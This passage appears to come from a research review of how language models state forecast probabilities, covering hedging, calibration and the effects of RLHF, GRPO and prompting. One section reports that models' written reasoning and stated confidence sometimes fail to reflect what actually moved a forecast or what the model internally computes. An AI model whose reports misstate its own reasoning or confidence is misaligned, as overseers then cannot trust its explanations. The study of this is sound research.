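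In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (De Bruin et al., 2000), a large sample of adolescents and adults answered 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would experience something than when asked about the risk to one person. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers gave more 50s, as did people answering about events they felt they couldn't control.

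The largest of these experiments suggests that changing the format removes only some of the 50s. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions about things like catching the flu or dying within ten years. They randomly assigned each person to type a number, click on a line from 0 to 100 percent, or click on the line and then refine the answer under a magnifier. The share of exact 50s was 10 percentage points lower with the line than with typing, and 12 points lower with the magnifier.

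Much of that drop occurred because the two visual scales recorded answers to two decimal places, so a person aiming for 50 could easily register 50.13. After the researchers rounded all answers to whole numbers, the drops shrank to 4 and 5 points. Even these may be slightly too large, since someone aiming for 50 can click on 48.

Removing a 50 doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, examined how to redistribute the excess 50s. Their comparisons suggested that people who write 50 without meaning the number will probably choose almost any point when shown a scale. Their ignorance is then harder to spot because their answers no longer cluster at 50. The Dutch answers didn't become less valid with visual scales, however, since they correlated with people's health and behaviour about as well as in the other formats,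 or slightly better.

Researchers can also ask people what they meant by their answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People who answered 50 percent were more likely than others to say they had no idea or that nobody could know.

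### Do chat models use 50 in the same way?

A chat model normally answers in the open-ended format, choosing its own number, and it has learned from text in which people use "fifty-fifty" loosely, so it could plausibly have picked up the habit. Developers seem to expect something similar. Besides the instructions in *AlphaBet*, a prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a project for testing and training forecasting agents, includes a warning to the model that "reflexive hedging" will lower its score.

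The distributions of models' answers are better evidence than developers' warnings, and they give little support to the idea that 50 percent is a default answer. Survey researchers judge whether there are too many 50s by comparing them with the rest of the distribution. The twelve models in the 2023 tournament favoured 60, so their forecasts had no bump at 50. The conjecture study has many 50s but no lower ratings to compare them with, and 50 was the lowest rating that met the request.

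The survey experiments suggest better tests. A researcher could put the same questions to a model in several formats and see whether the 50s disappear, or ask about 100 similar cases instead of one. It would be easier to ask the model afterwards whether its 50 was an estimate or a guess, but its answer might be no more reliable than the self-rated confidence that Dai and colleagues found to be noisy.

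### Two 50s with different evidence behind them

Even an honest forecast of 50 percent doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose you start out considering every possible rate of heads for a coin equally likely. You should give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads after seeing one head in two tosses, and also after seeing 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, your forecast should rise to 60 percent in the first case but only to about 51 percent in the second.

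A Beta distribution can represent the difference. It spreads belief over all probabilities from 0 to 1, using two numbers, a and b, that act much like counts of evidence for and against. Here a is one more than the number of heads, and b is one more than the number of tails. The mean is m = a/(a + b), and the variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1).

| Evidence | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after one more head |
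|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 22 points | 60% |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | Beta(21, 21) | 50% | 8 points | 51% |

Only the mean matters for a bet on just the next toss, and both forecasts have the same expected Brier score. The spread matters once new evidence arrives, because it determines how far the forecast should move. A person who reads only "50 percent" can't tell which forecast they have.

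Language models don't keep track of this difference reliably. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models evidence about a coin, either as a full sequence of tosses or as a summary of the counts. They then added new tosses, usually sixteen, and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. An ideal reasoner would treat 64 old tosses as worth 64 new ones. These models treated them as worth between 20 and 53 when the evidence was a sequence, and between 9 and 151 when it was a summary.

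The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the same evidence was worth between 58 and 67 in either form. The researchers conclude that the models retain an answer without the evidence behind it and recover the evidence by rereading the text. If this also applies to forecasts of real events, a model that sees only its earlier "50 percent" can't determine how much confidence to place in it, but one that also sees its notes might. The experiment doesn't establish this, because coin tosses are much easier to count than news reports. It also didn't test whether models use 50 to mean "don't know".

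### A calibrator that estimates the spread

Dai and colleagues used this idea to build a correction method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. (A "Bernoulli" event is a single yes-or-no event with a given probability.) A small language model with about a billion parameters takes the question and another model's forecast as input and produces a mixture of five Beta distributions. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and the variance estimates how uncertain that forecast is. The calibrator has no access to the original model's internal state, so the variance doesn't measure that model's uncertainty.

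The calibrator can't learn how wide its distribution should be from outcomes alone. Each event has a single yes-or-no outcome, and the training penalty depends only on the distribution's mean. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) have standard deviations of 7 and 20 percentage points, but they receive the same penalty because both have a mean of 60 percent.

The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, they used the spread of individual forecasts. Polymarket has only one price at a time, so they used the range of prices while the market was open. Both measure evidence only indirectly. Forecasters may agree because they have all read the same article, and a price may move a lot because important news arrived.

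The calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score to 0.125, slightly better than the 0.129 from Platt scaling. It also raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.742, while Platt scaling left it unchanged. Because the calibrator reads the question, it can assign different probabilities to two questions that the original model rated at 50 percent. A version trained on outcomes alone scored 0.128, so human forecasts contributed only a little to the gain.

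A calibrator that saw the question but no forecast from another model scored 0.140, better than Claude's uncorrected forecasts, though its AUC was only 0.650. It had probably learned how often different kinds of question resolve "yes", which would have helped with the conjectures because their base rate was far from 50 percent.

Dai and colleagues found that forecasts with higher variance had larger errors, and that variance predicted error better than the confidence the original models reported. Part of this relationship is automatic, because for a fixed sum of a and b, a Beta distribution's variance is largest when its mean is 50 percent, where even a perfectly calibrated forecast has its largest expected Brier score. Testing whether the variance adds information beyond the forecast itself would require comparing questions with the same corrected forecast but different variances.

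## How training changes the spread of a model's forecasts

Schoenegger and Park, Halawi and colleagues, and Alur and colleagues all suspected that tuning makes chat models hedge, but none of them compared a model's forecasts before and after tuning. People usually attribute the hedging to RLHF, but that explanation can mean at least three different things, each of which predicts a different pattern.

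Chat models may hedge because raters prefer cautious answers. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually see a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so they can judge only how sensible it sounds. If moderate numbers sound more sensible, the model should hedge on every subject, and the hedging should first appear when developers train on preferences.

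Another possibility is that safety training discourages firm claims about the future. If so, hedging should be strongest on sensitive subjects such as wars, elections and deaths, and weak on sports or the weather. It should also appear alongside refusals, which Halawi and colleagues saw often.

The remaining explanation is that the model's probabilities were never scored during training. Without that feedback, its forecasts could be too close to 50 percent, too extreme, or skewed toward round numbers, so this explanation doesn't specifically predict hedging. If it is right, training on a proper score, such as the Brier score, will improve calibration whichever way the forecasts were wrong.

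### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI used multiple-choice exam questions and measured the probabilities that the model computed internally for the answer letters. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between those probabilities and how often the answers were correct, rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, or from less than 1 percentage point to about 7.

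The shift was towards overconfidence, the opposite of hedging. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites OpenAI's report and an earlier study by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that RLHF can "collapse" a model's output distribution, meaning the model puts too much probability on a few answers.

However, a model may know the answer to an exam question, and its internal probability for the letter B is different from a number it writes in a sentence. A collapse could also produce a cluster of moderate forecasts. Suppose an untuned model writes anything from 20 to 90 percent when asked the same question repeatedly, and 60 is its most common answer. A tuned model that has collapsed onto that answer will write 60 nearly every time. Its probability is now concentrated on one number, but that number is a moderate forecast. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

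*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the stage of tuning that harms calibration. It tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the original, one trained to imitate example answers, and one further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers labelled as better and worse. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

The researchers' explanation is that the first two stages use a proper score, so the model does best by giving each possible next word its true probability, both when predicting text and when imitating example answers. Preference training only rewards making the better answer more likely than the worse one. This supports the idea that preference training damages calibration, but the evidence again comes from questions with known answers, and a calibration error doesn't show whether the model's probabilities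 became more extreme or moved closer to 50 percent.

### Do raters reward caution?

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) checks more directly what preference training rewards, by having a reward model score answers worded with different degrees of certainty. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with words of certainty scored 0.82, and those with words of doubt scored −1.86. A chat model that learns from these scores will avoid expressing doubt. Accordingly, the RLHF models in the study used more words of certainty than of doubt, while the base models and those tuned only to follow instructions did the opposite.

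This counts against the idea that RLHF favors caution, but less than it seems to. "I'm not sure, but perhaps" makes an answer less useful, whereas "about 60 percent" directly answers a forecasting question. A reward model could penalize the first and reward the second. The human ratings also differed from the reward model's scores. Words of certainty were slightly more common in the answers people rejected than in those they chose (2.95 against 2.72 percent), so the raters didn't favor emphatic claims. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to give a reward model otherwise identical forecasts of 60, 75 and 90 percent and compare the scores.

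The claim that nobody graded the probabilities has better support. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. That scoring would train a model to answer exam questions even when it is unsure, but wouldn't teach it whether to write 60 or 80 percent for an event next month.

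### Which rewards favor an honest probability

For an event with probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, a model therefore maximizes its expected reward by forecasting p = q.

Now suppose the model gets 1 point if its forecast is on the correct side of 50 percent and nothing otherwise. If the true chance is 70 percent, any forecast above 50 has an expected reward of 0.7 points, so the model has no incentive to choose an honest 70 over a timid 51 or a bold 99. A reward equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome is worse. A forecast of p then has an expected reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when the model claims to be certain.

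Models that solve math problems usually learn from right-or-wrong rewards. Sarfati and colleagues note that these rewards score a confident error the same as a cautious one, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. They describe a remedy by Damani and others, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. The reward combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier term for the stated confidence.

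This combination works because the two parts don't conflict in expectation. If the model's answer has a chance a of being right and it states confidence c, the expected reward is

a − [(c − a)² + a(1 − a)] = a² − (c − a)²

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence c equals a, the probability that its answer is right. The expected score is then a². Since a² rises with a, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it can't gain by picking a bad answer and correctly reporting low confidence in it.

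Forecasters have used a similar reward with mixed results. *AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which gives two points for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo. (These scores add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2.) Both differences were small compared with the margins of error. The model also gives only one answer and its confidence under this method, so the researchers had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes. This is a handicap on Forecast-Dojo, where questions have about eight outcomes on average.

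### One reward, two very different distributions

A Brier reward favors honest probabilities, but the training algorithm can undo this effect. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with news headlines from before the forecast date. Every version trained by reinforcement learning used the negative Brier score as its reward.

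After training with a standard algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 percent. With a modified version that left out one division, the share was 7.9 percent. It was 13.1 percent in a run that added 100,000 machine-written questions and guardrails against gibberish and missing explanations. Turtel and colleagues trained both the modified GRPO and a related method, ReMax, on the larger set and don't say which produced the 13.1 percent, so the guardrails' effect can't be isolated.

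The extreme forecasts did not always match the model's reasoning. In one case it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", although a probability of 1 allows no chance of error.

The published scores are mostly for other runs than the published shares. All of them come from the same 1,265 test questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
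| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Modified GRPO, larger set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, larger set, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Turtel and colleagues show the standard GRPO run's score only in a chart, but they say that ReMax was the most accurate of the models trained on 10,000 questions. If the standard run was one of these, as it seems to have been, it scored no better than 0.199, which means its forecasts were too extreme. A calibrated forecaster's expected squared error on a forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.09 for forecasts below 10 or above 90 percent and at most 0.25 for the rest. A calibrated forecaster with 39.3 percent of its forecasts in the extreme ranges would therefore score at most about 0.187, and well below that with many forecasts at exactly 0 or 1.

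### How normalizing the reward makes a model bolder

GRPO works by comparing several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of forecasts for one question, four in this study.
2. Each forecast earns its reward once the outcome is known.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Training makes forecasts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

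The modified version leaves out step 4, which keeps the size of the updates steady. This helps in many kinds of training, but in forecasting the step also removes the information that the penalty for a confident mistake is far larger than the reward for a confident success.

Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and the model writes 90 percent twice and 100 percent twice.

| | Event happens (90% of cases) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
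|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Reward for saying 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Push towards 100% without division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Push towards 100% with division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without the division, training favors 90 percent, because the rare large loss from forecasting 100 percent outweighs the frequent tiny gains. The division makes every win and every loss count as 1, however large the difference was. In this example, the forecast of 100 percent is closer to the outcome nine times out of ten, so training strongly favors it over the honest forecast of 90 percent.

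*AlphaBet* derives a general formula for this effect, extending an earlier analysis of yes-or-no events by Bereket and Leskovec. With a large group of forecasts, the division makes the model aim at a distorted target. The formula computes this target by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread that the rewards would have if that outcome occurred, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

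Suppose a model's forecasts for a yes-or-no event are close together around p. The spread of their rewards is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't, so the target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecasts. If the true probability is 60 percent, or 1.5 to 1, a model that forecasts 60 percent will be pushed towards 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. This first step is the same as extremizing with a coefficient of 2. Once the model forecasts 69 percent, the target rises to 77 percent, and it keeps rising as the forecasts do.

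The distortion doesn't always make forecasts bolder. If the true chance is 60 percent and the model's forecasts are around 40 percent, the odds cancel out and the target is 50 percent. The formula assumes that the forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, but forecasting agents often find different articles in different runs.

*AlphaBet* tested the prediction by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, keeping everything else the same. With a Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. About half of that gap came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score of 2. The version with the division produced 121 of them in 3,188 attempts, and the other version produced three.

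A second pair of runs is cleaner evidence. In these runs, the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Both versions produced few unusable answers, and they scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, where lower is better. An even split among the outcomes would have scored 0.771, and the untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the model worse. How often the model's favorite outcome was correct did not differ significantly in either pair. The additional error came mainly from miscalibration, and the forecasts were more extreme.

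### What outcome training did to newer forecasters

The results with and without the division show that a training detail can greatly change the distribution of forecasts. They don't show that ordinary chat models start out with forecasts bunched near 50 percent, and some clearly don't.

*Forecast-Dojo* tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that Alibaba had already tuned to reason and answer users. Its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were far too bold, scoring 0.352 on the ordinary Brier scale (0.704 on the scale from 0 to 2), much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. After being trained to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger Qwen model, it scored 0.270, still slightly worse than always saying 50 percent. The training also raised searches and other tool uses from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, so it may have improved the evidence the model gathered as well as the probabilities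 it gave.

*AlphaBet* separated these two effects. It gave the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training to both versions of the model, with no further searching. On the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Switching to the articles found after training improved either version's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities.

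With no articles to read, the trained version scored 0.765 and the untrained one 0.801, where lower is better. An even split would have scored 0.771. The untrained model was apparently overconfident, though the margins of error are wide enough that it may have been no worse than an even split.

Training can also make a model better at choosing which questions get extreme forecasts, without changing how many do. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a forecaster trained with reinforcement learning gave 26 of its 126 forecasts (21 percent) a confidence above 90 percent, about the same share as the model it started from. All 26 were correct. The original model had given 42 percent of its forecasts a confidence above 80 percent, and only 77 percent of those were correct. Even if each of the 26 forecasts had only a 95 percent chance of being correct,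 all of them would be correct about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the trained model was too timid. The reward also penalized changes in probability that the evidence didn't support, which may have contributed to the improvement.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that reinforcement training on about 2,100 questions lowered a small Qwen model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The training also raised the share of questions on which the model submitted a usable forecast from 79 percent to nearly 100 percent. The drop in calibration error could have come from reducing either overconfidence or hedging.

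These results fit the explanation that ordinary training didn't grade probabilities, because the models improved once their training did grade them. They don't rule out the other two explanations, since a proper reward would also correct hedging that came from raters or safety training.

Training on outcomes could produce timid forecasts. Xu and colleagues warn that in some setups it may encourage models to forecast the base rate. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, so the model gets little guidance about which parts of its research helped. The base rate, meanwhile, is easy to learn and rarely turns out disastrously wrong.

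### Prompts that warn against hedging

*AlphaBet* and *Forecast-Dojo* gave their agents the same warning against "reflexive hedging". *Forecast-Dojo* included it in the prompts for all three settings: without search tools, with them, and with notes carried over from earlier forecasts. Neither project ran the models without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

Even with the warning, several models were too bold. Of the twelve models in the main *Forecast-Dojo* comparison, three did clearly worse than an even split when they had no search tools. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.896, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 0.882 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.805, compared with 0.771 for the even split. Part of this gap could come from the scoring, which counted probability on a mistyped option as lost. With search tools, all twelve models beat the even split. The models and the warning stayed the same, so access to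 evidence seems to have mattered more here than anything in the prompt about confidence.

Alur and colleagues reported that simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce the timidity they saw in o3. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested models on a related task, judging whether scientific evidence supports a claim. Half of the claims had support, but the models' probabilities were too low on average. Telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 improved calibration modestly but made them worse at separating supported claims from unsupported ones. Training on a proper score improved both. The instruction corrected a bias towards "no", not towards the middle, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well warnings against hedging work. But it shows that a prompt can improve the average forecast while making individual forecasts less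 informative.

### The comparison that would settle it

Testing whether RLHF causes hedging would require forecasts on the same questions from the same model before and after RLHF. The closest published comparison seems to be in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which tested the original and tuned versions of smaller and larger Meta models. The effect of post-training on the forecasts depended on model size.

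That comparison differs from the ideal one in two ways. First, the tuned versions had gone through RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training in output formats. Meta has not released versions from between these stages, so the researchers say they can't attribute the effect to RLHF. Second, the models continued series of numbers instead of giving probabilities for events, because the original versions don't reliably follow the format of a conversation. The score measured how well a whole range of predicted values matched the number that occurred, so it can't be converted into a correction coefficient for yes-or-no forecasts.

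A better test would use a family of models with a public version from each training stage, such as the three based on Mistral-7B. Researchers would give every version the same questions and articles, collect several forecasts for each question, and estimate a correction coefficient at each stage. If the coefficient rose above 1 only after preference training, that would support the claim about raters. If it rose after safety training, but only on sensitive subjects, that would support the claim about safety. If the untuned version was already miscalibrated and later stages changed little until the model was trained on outcomes, the lack of graded probabilities would be the more likely cause.

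The original version would need a different prompt, for instance a list of past questions with probabilities and outcomes that it could continue. The researchers would have to give the tuned versions the same list, or they might mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of tuning. The models would also have to be reasonably good forecasters, and Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023, may not be. If it can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, forecasts near 50 percent wouldn't show that it understates its evidence.

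## Stated numbers compared with internal signals and hedging words

Researchers who can see inside a model can check whether it computes something more accurate than the number it writes. Sarfati and colleagues checked Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions with known outcomes. Eternis co-wrote the study with Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining how models work internally.

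The questions are open-ended, such as which court a rapper charged with a terror offence will first appear in. Most prompts include about five news articles, and the model writes a short answer and the probability that this answer is right.

Those probabilities average about 50 percent, but only about 37 percent of the model's answers are right, so it is overconfident rather than hedging. About 22 percent of its forecasts are above 90 percent, so they don't cluster at 50, and even 50 percent is a bold forecast on an open-ended question. The study can therefore show a gap between an internal signal and a stated number, but it can't show that the model hedges in its stated number while being bolder internally.

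### Training a probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as input. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs as follows:

1. The forecaster answers tens of thousands of questions, and another language model marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The researchers record one layer's activations for the prompt and the reasoning.
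3. The probe condenses them into a summary. The simplest version averages them over the whole text, while the version the researchers preferred records which activations rise and fall together.
4. The probe multiplies each number in the summary by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right.
5. Training adjusts the weights using a proper score. The forecaster itself doesn't change.

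The researchers also trained probes on two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that had not been adapted to these questions. The table compares the probes with the models' stated confidence on about 3,000 test runs per model. A higher AUROC means confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
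|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

On the Eternis model, the probe had half the calibration error of the stated numbers but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated numbers were nearly calibrated below 50 percent and much too high above it. Answers given 75 percent were right 44 percent of the time, and answers given 93 percent were right 70 percent of the time. The probe's improvement came mostly from correcting this overconfidence.

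Fitting an ordinary correction of the stated numbers to the same outcomes might have worked as well as the probe. In the study's test on competition mathematics, which used a Qwen model trained to state its confidence, corrected stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The researchers conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", but the Eternis model is weak evidence for that because the AUROCs were equal.

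GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence. A probe of its activations also separated right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence did. Some of its reasoning contained a draft probability that the probe could have picked up, but after the researchers removed those runs, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher than that of the stated confidence (95 percent interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left an advantage of 0.055, with an interval that included zero. GLM-4.5-Air's activations therefore carried information about its accuracy that its stated confidence didn't reflect. The model's calibration error doesn't show whether the stated numbers were too high or too low.

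### Answers settled before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much the written reasoning contributes to a forecast. They used a larger Eternis model with 32 billion parameters and inserted an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer immediately. They compared ten of these runs per question with ten ordinary ones.

On 302 test questions, the immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer 67 percent of the time. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4 percent of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72 percent.

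Reasoning hardly changed the stated confidence. The correlation between confidence stated with and without reasoning was 0.90, with no systematic shift up or down. This counts against the suggestion in Xu and colleagues' survey that long reasoning raises confidence without adding evidence. But on two thirds of the questions, reasoning concentrated more of the model's internal probability on the leading answer.

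The model had all its articles in the prompt and couldn't search for more, so it got no new evidence while reasoning. A system like Bridgewater's, which searches while it reasons, could behave differently.

### Articles that moved the forecast but not the reasoning

Readers often use a model's explanation to judge whether its forecast is reasonable. To test whether the explanation shows what influenced the number, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompts. This gave them 1,303 comparisons on 354 questions. For each comparison, they averaged the stated probability over three runs with the article and three without it.

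In 460 comparisons, the average moved by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23 percent), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt, so a reader of the explanation would have had little sign that the article mattered.

Some of these cases are probably chance. If single runs vary by 6 points, as o3's did, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points about 30 percent of the time even when the prompt is the same, and the share here was 35 percent. The model may also have switched to a different answer, in which case the two probabilities refer to different answers. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a short but important change in the argument.

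The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated number in 78.5 percent of the 107 cases. This suggests the shifts were not just noise in the stated number, although random differences between the same runs could have moved both the number and the estimate.

The model more often disclosed its use of evidence that the researchers added. When they inserted a fabricated article, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81 percent of 489 questions. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5 percent.

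Given these results, quoting a model's reasoning as evidence of hedging, as Alur and colleagues did with o3, calls for caution. A sentence about taking off a point for unknown risks may describe how the model arrived at its number, or it may have been written after the model had already settled on roughly that number.

### One number, two guesses or a full distribution

Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can change how they ask for its confidence. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three ways of asking. The model gave one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a probability each, or a probability for every possible answer, adding up to 100 percent. For open questions, the full distribution included "None of the above". The researchers used medical, general-knowledge and similar questions, not forecasts.

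The table shows the results on multiple-choice questions for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and for Qwen3-4B, a small model.

| Format | GPT-4.1: answers right | GPT-4.1: calibration error | Qwen3-4B: answers right | Qwen3-4B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 72.0% | 0.263 | 53.5% | 0.425 |
| Two guesses | 71.3% | 0.178 | 54.5% | 0.393 |
| Full distribution | 71.4% | 0.136 | 54.5% | 0.202 |

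If all of the error was overconfidence, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence was about 98 percent when it gave one number and about 85 percent when it had to divide 100 percent among the options. Its answers were about equally accurate either way.

Part of this improvement comes simply from making the probabilities add up to 100 percent. When Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement, GPT-4.1's calibration error rose to 0.223. When they then divided each probability by the total, the error fell to 0.109, lower than when the model had to make the numbers add up itself. But on open questions, the rescaled probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own distribution did, with an AUROC of 0.674 against 0.718.

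On olympiad mathematics, asking Qwen3-4B for a full distribution raised its calibration error from 0.239 to 0.305 and lowered its accuracy from 73 to 67 percent. A calculation usually leads to one answer, so the model has no obvious alternatives to list.

For a yes-or-no forecast, a single probability is already a full distribution. For questions with three or more outcomes, requiring the probabilities to total 100 percent could help, since GPT-5.1's separate forecasts often had totals far from 100. But dividing by the total doesn't undo hedging. If hedging turns forecasts of 80, 10 and 10 percent into 60, 34 and 34, dividing by the total gives 47, 27 and 27, which puts the leading forecast even further below 80. A method that reduces overconfidence on factual questions can therefore make a hedged forecast even less confident.

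### Hearsay, facts and five estimates

The wording of the evidence also affects how far a model moves its probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on everyday scenes, using 240 scenes for two configurations and 120 for the rest. Each scene came with a statement that might be true of it, one extra sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. In separate chats, the models gave the statement's probability without an extra sentence and with each one. The extra sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

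Nobody knows the true probabilities for these scenes, so the study measures how far the models' numbers moved but not which were more accurate. When the models received the sentence as a fact, their probabilities moved by an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction, depending on the model. When they received it as hearsay, the probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations.

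OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol discounted hearsay more when it opposed a statement than when it supported one. A supporting sentence raised the statement's probability by 26 points when presented as fact and 23 when presented as hearsay. An opposing sentence lowered it by 25 points as fact but only 16.5 as hearsay. If forecasts work the same way, writing "I heard the deal is off" will lower the deal's forecast probability less than writing "the deal is off".

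When asked directly for one number, the models often gave an extreme answer, at least for everyday scenes. About 25 percent of gpt-6.1-sol's answers were at most 5 or at least 95 percent, as were 42 percent of those from OLMo-2, a small open model.

Jhang also asked for five estimates with weights and took their weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme answers to 14 percent for gpt-6.1-sol and 5 percent for OLMo-2, but it also made the models respond less to evidence. OLMo-2's average movement fell from 20 points to 6, Qwen3-8B's from 19 to 11 and gpt-6.1-sol's from 25 to 23. Averaging explains part of the drop, because Qwen3-8B's most heavily weighted estimate still moved by 14 points. A researcher who used only this format with the small models might conclude that they avoid extremes and react too little to evidence, but much of both effects comes from how the question is asked.

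In a smaller test in the same study, when two older OpenAI models wrote a few sentences of reasoning before their number, the share of extreme answers fell from 13 to 9 percent for one and from 18 to 11 percent for the other. Reasoning didn't make the Eternis model's stated numbers more extreme either.

### Matching words to probabilities

Many chat answers give a word such as "likely" instead of a number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine models choose such words. They gave each model 100 probabilities from a simulated prediction system and asked it to summarize them with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" through "about as likely as not" to "virtually certain".

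Their calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, and it penalizes a model for leaving phrases unused. It doesn't involve outcomes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Qwen3-32B was next with 0.78, followed by Qwen3-4B with 0.70. The researchers also compared the models' choices with the probability ranges that experts assign to these phrases. GPT-5.4's average error was 8 percentage points, while seven of the other models had average errors of 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point.

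The models did much worse with a second list of phrases, which described how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and the models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of how widely the 100 probabilities varied. This resembles using 50 percent as a default. However, the widest simulated distributions had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so a careful person might also have avoided "completely uncertain" and scored lower for it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

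Stating the most likely value and the strength of the evidence in the prompt didn't improve the choice of words, so the difficulty seems to lie in turning a known number into a phrase.

### Does asking a model to hedge help?

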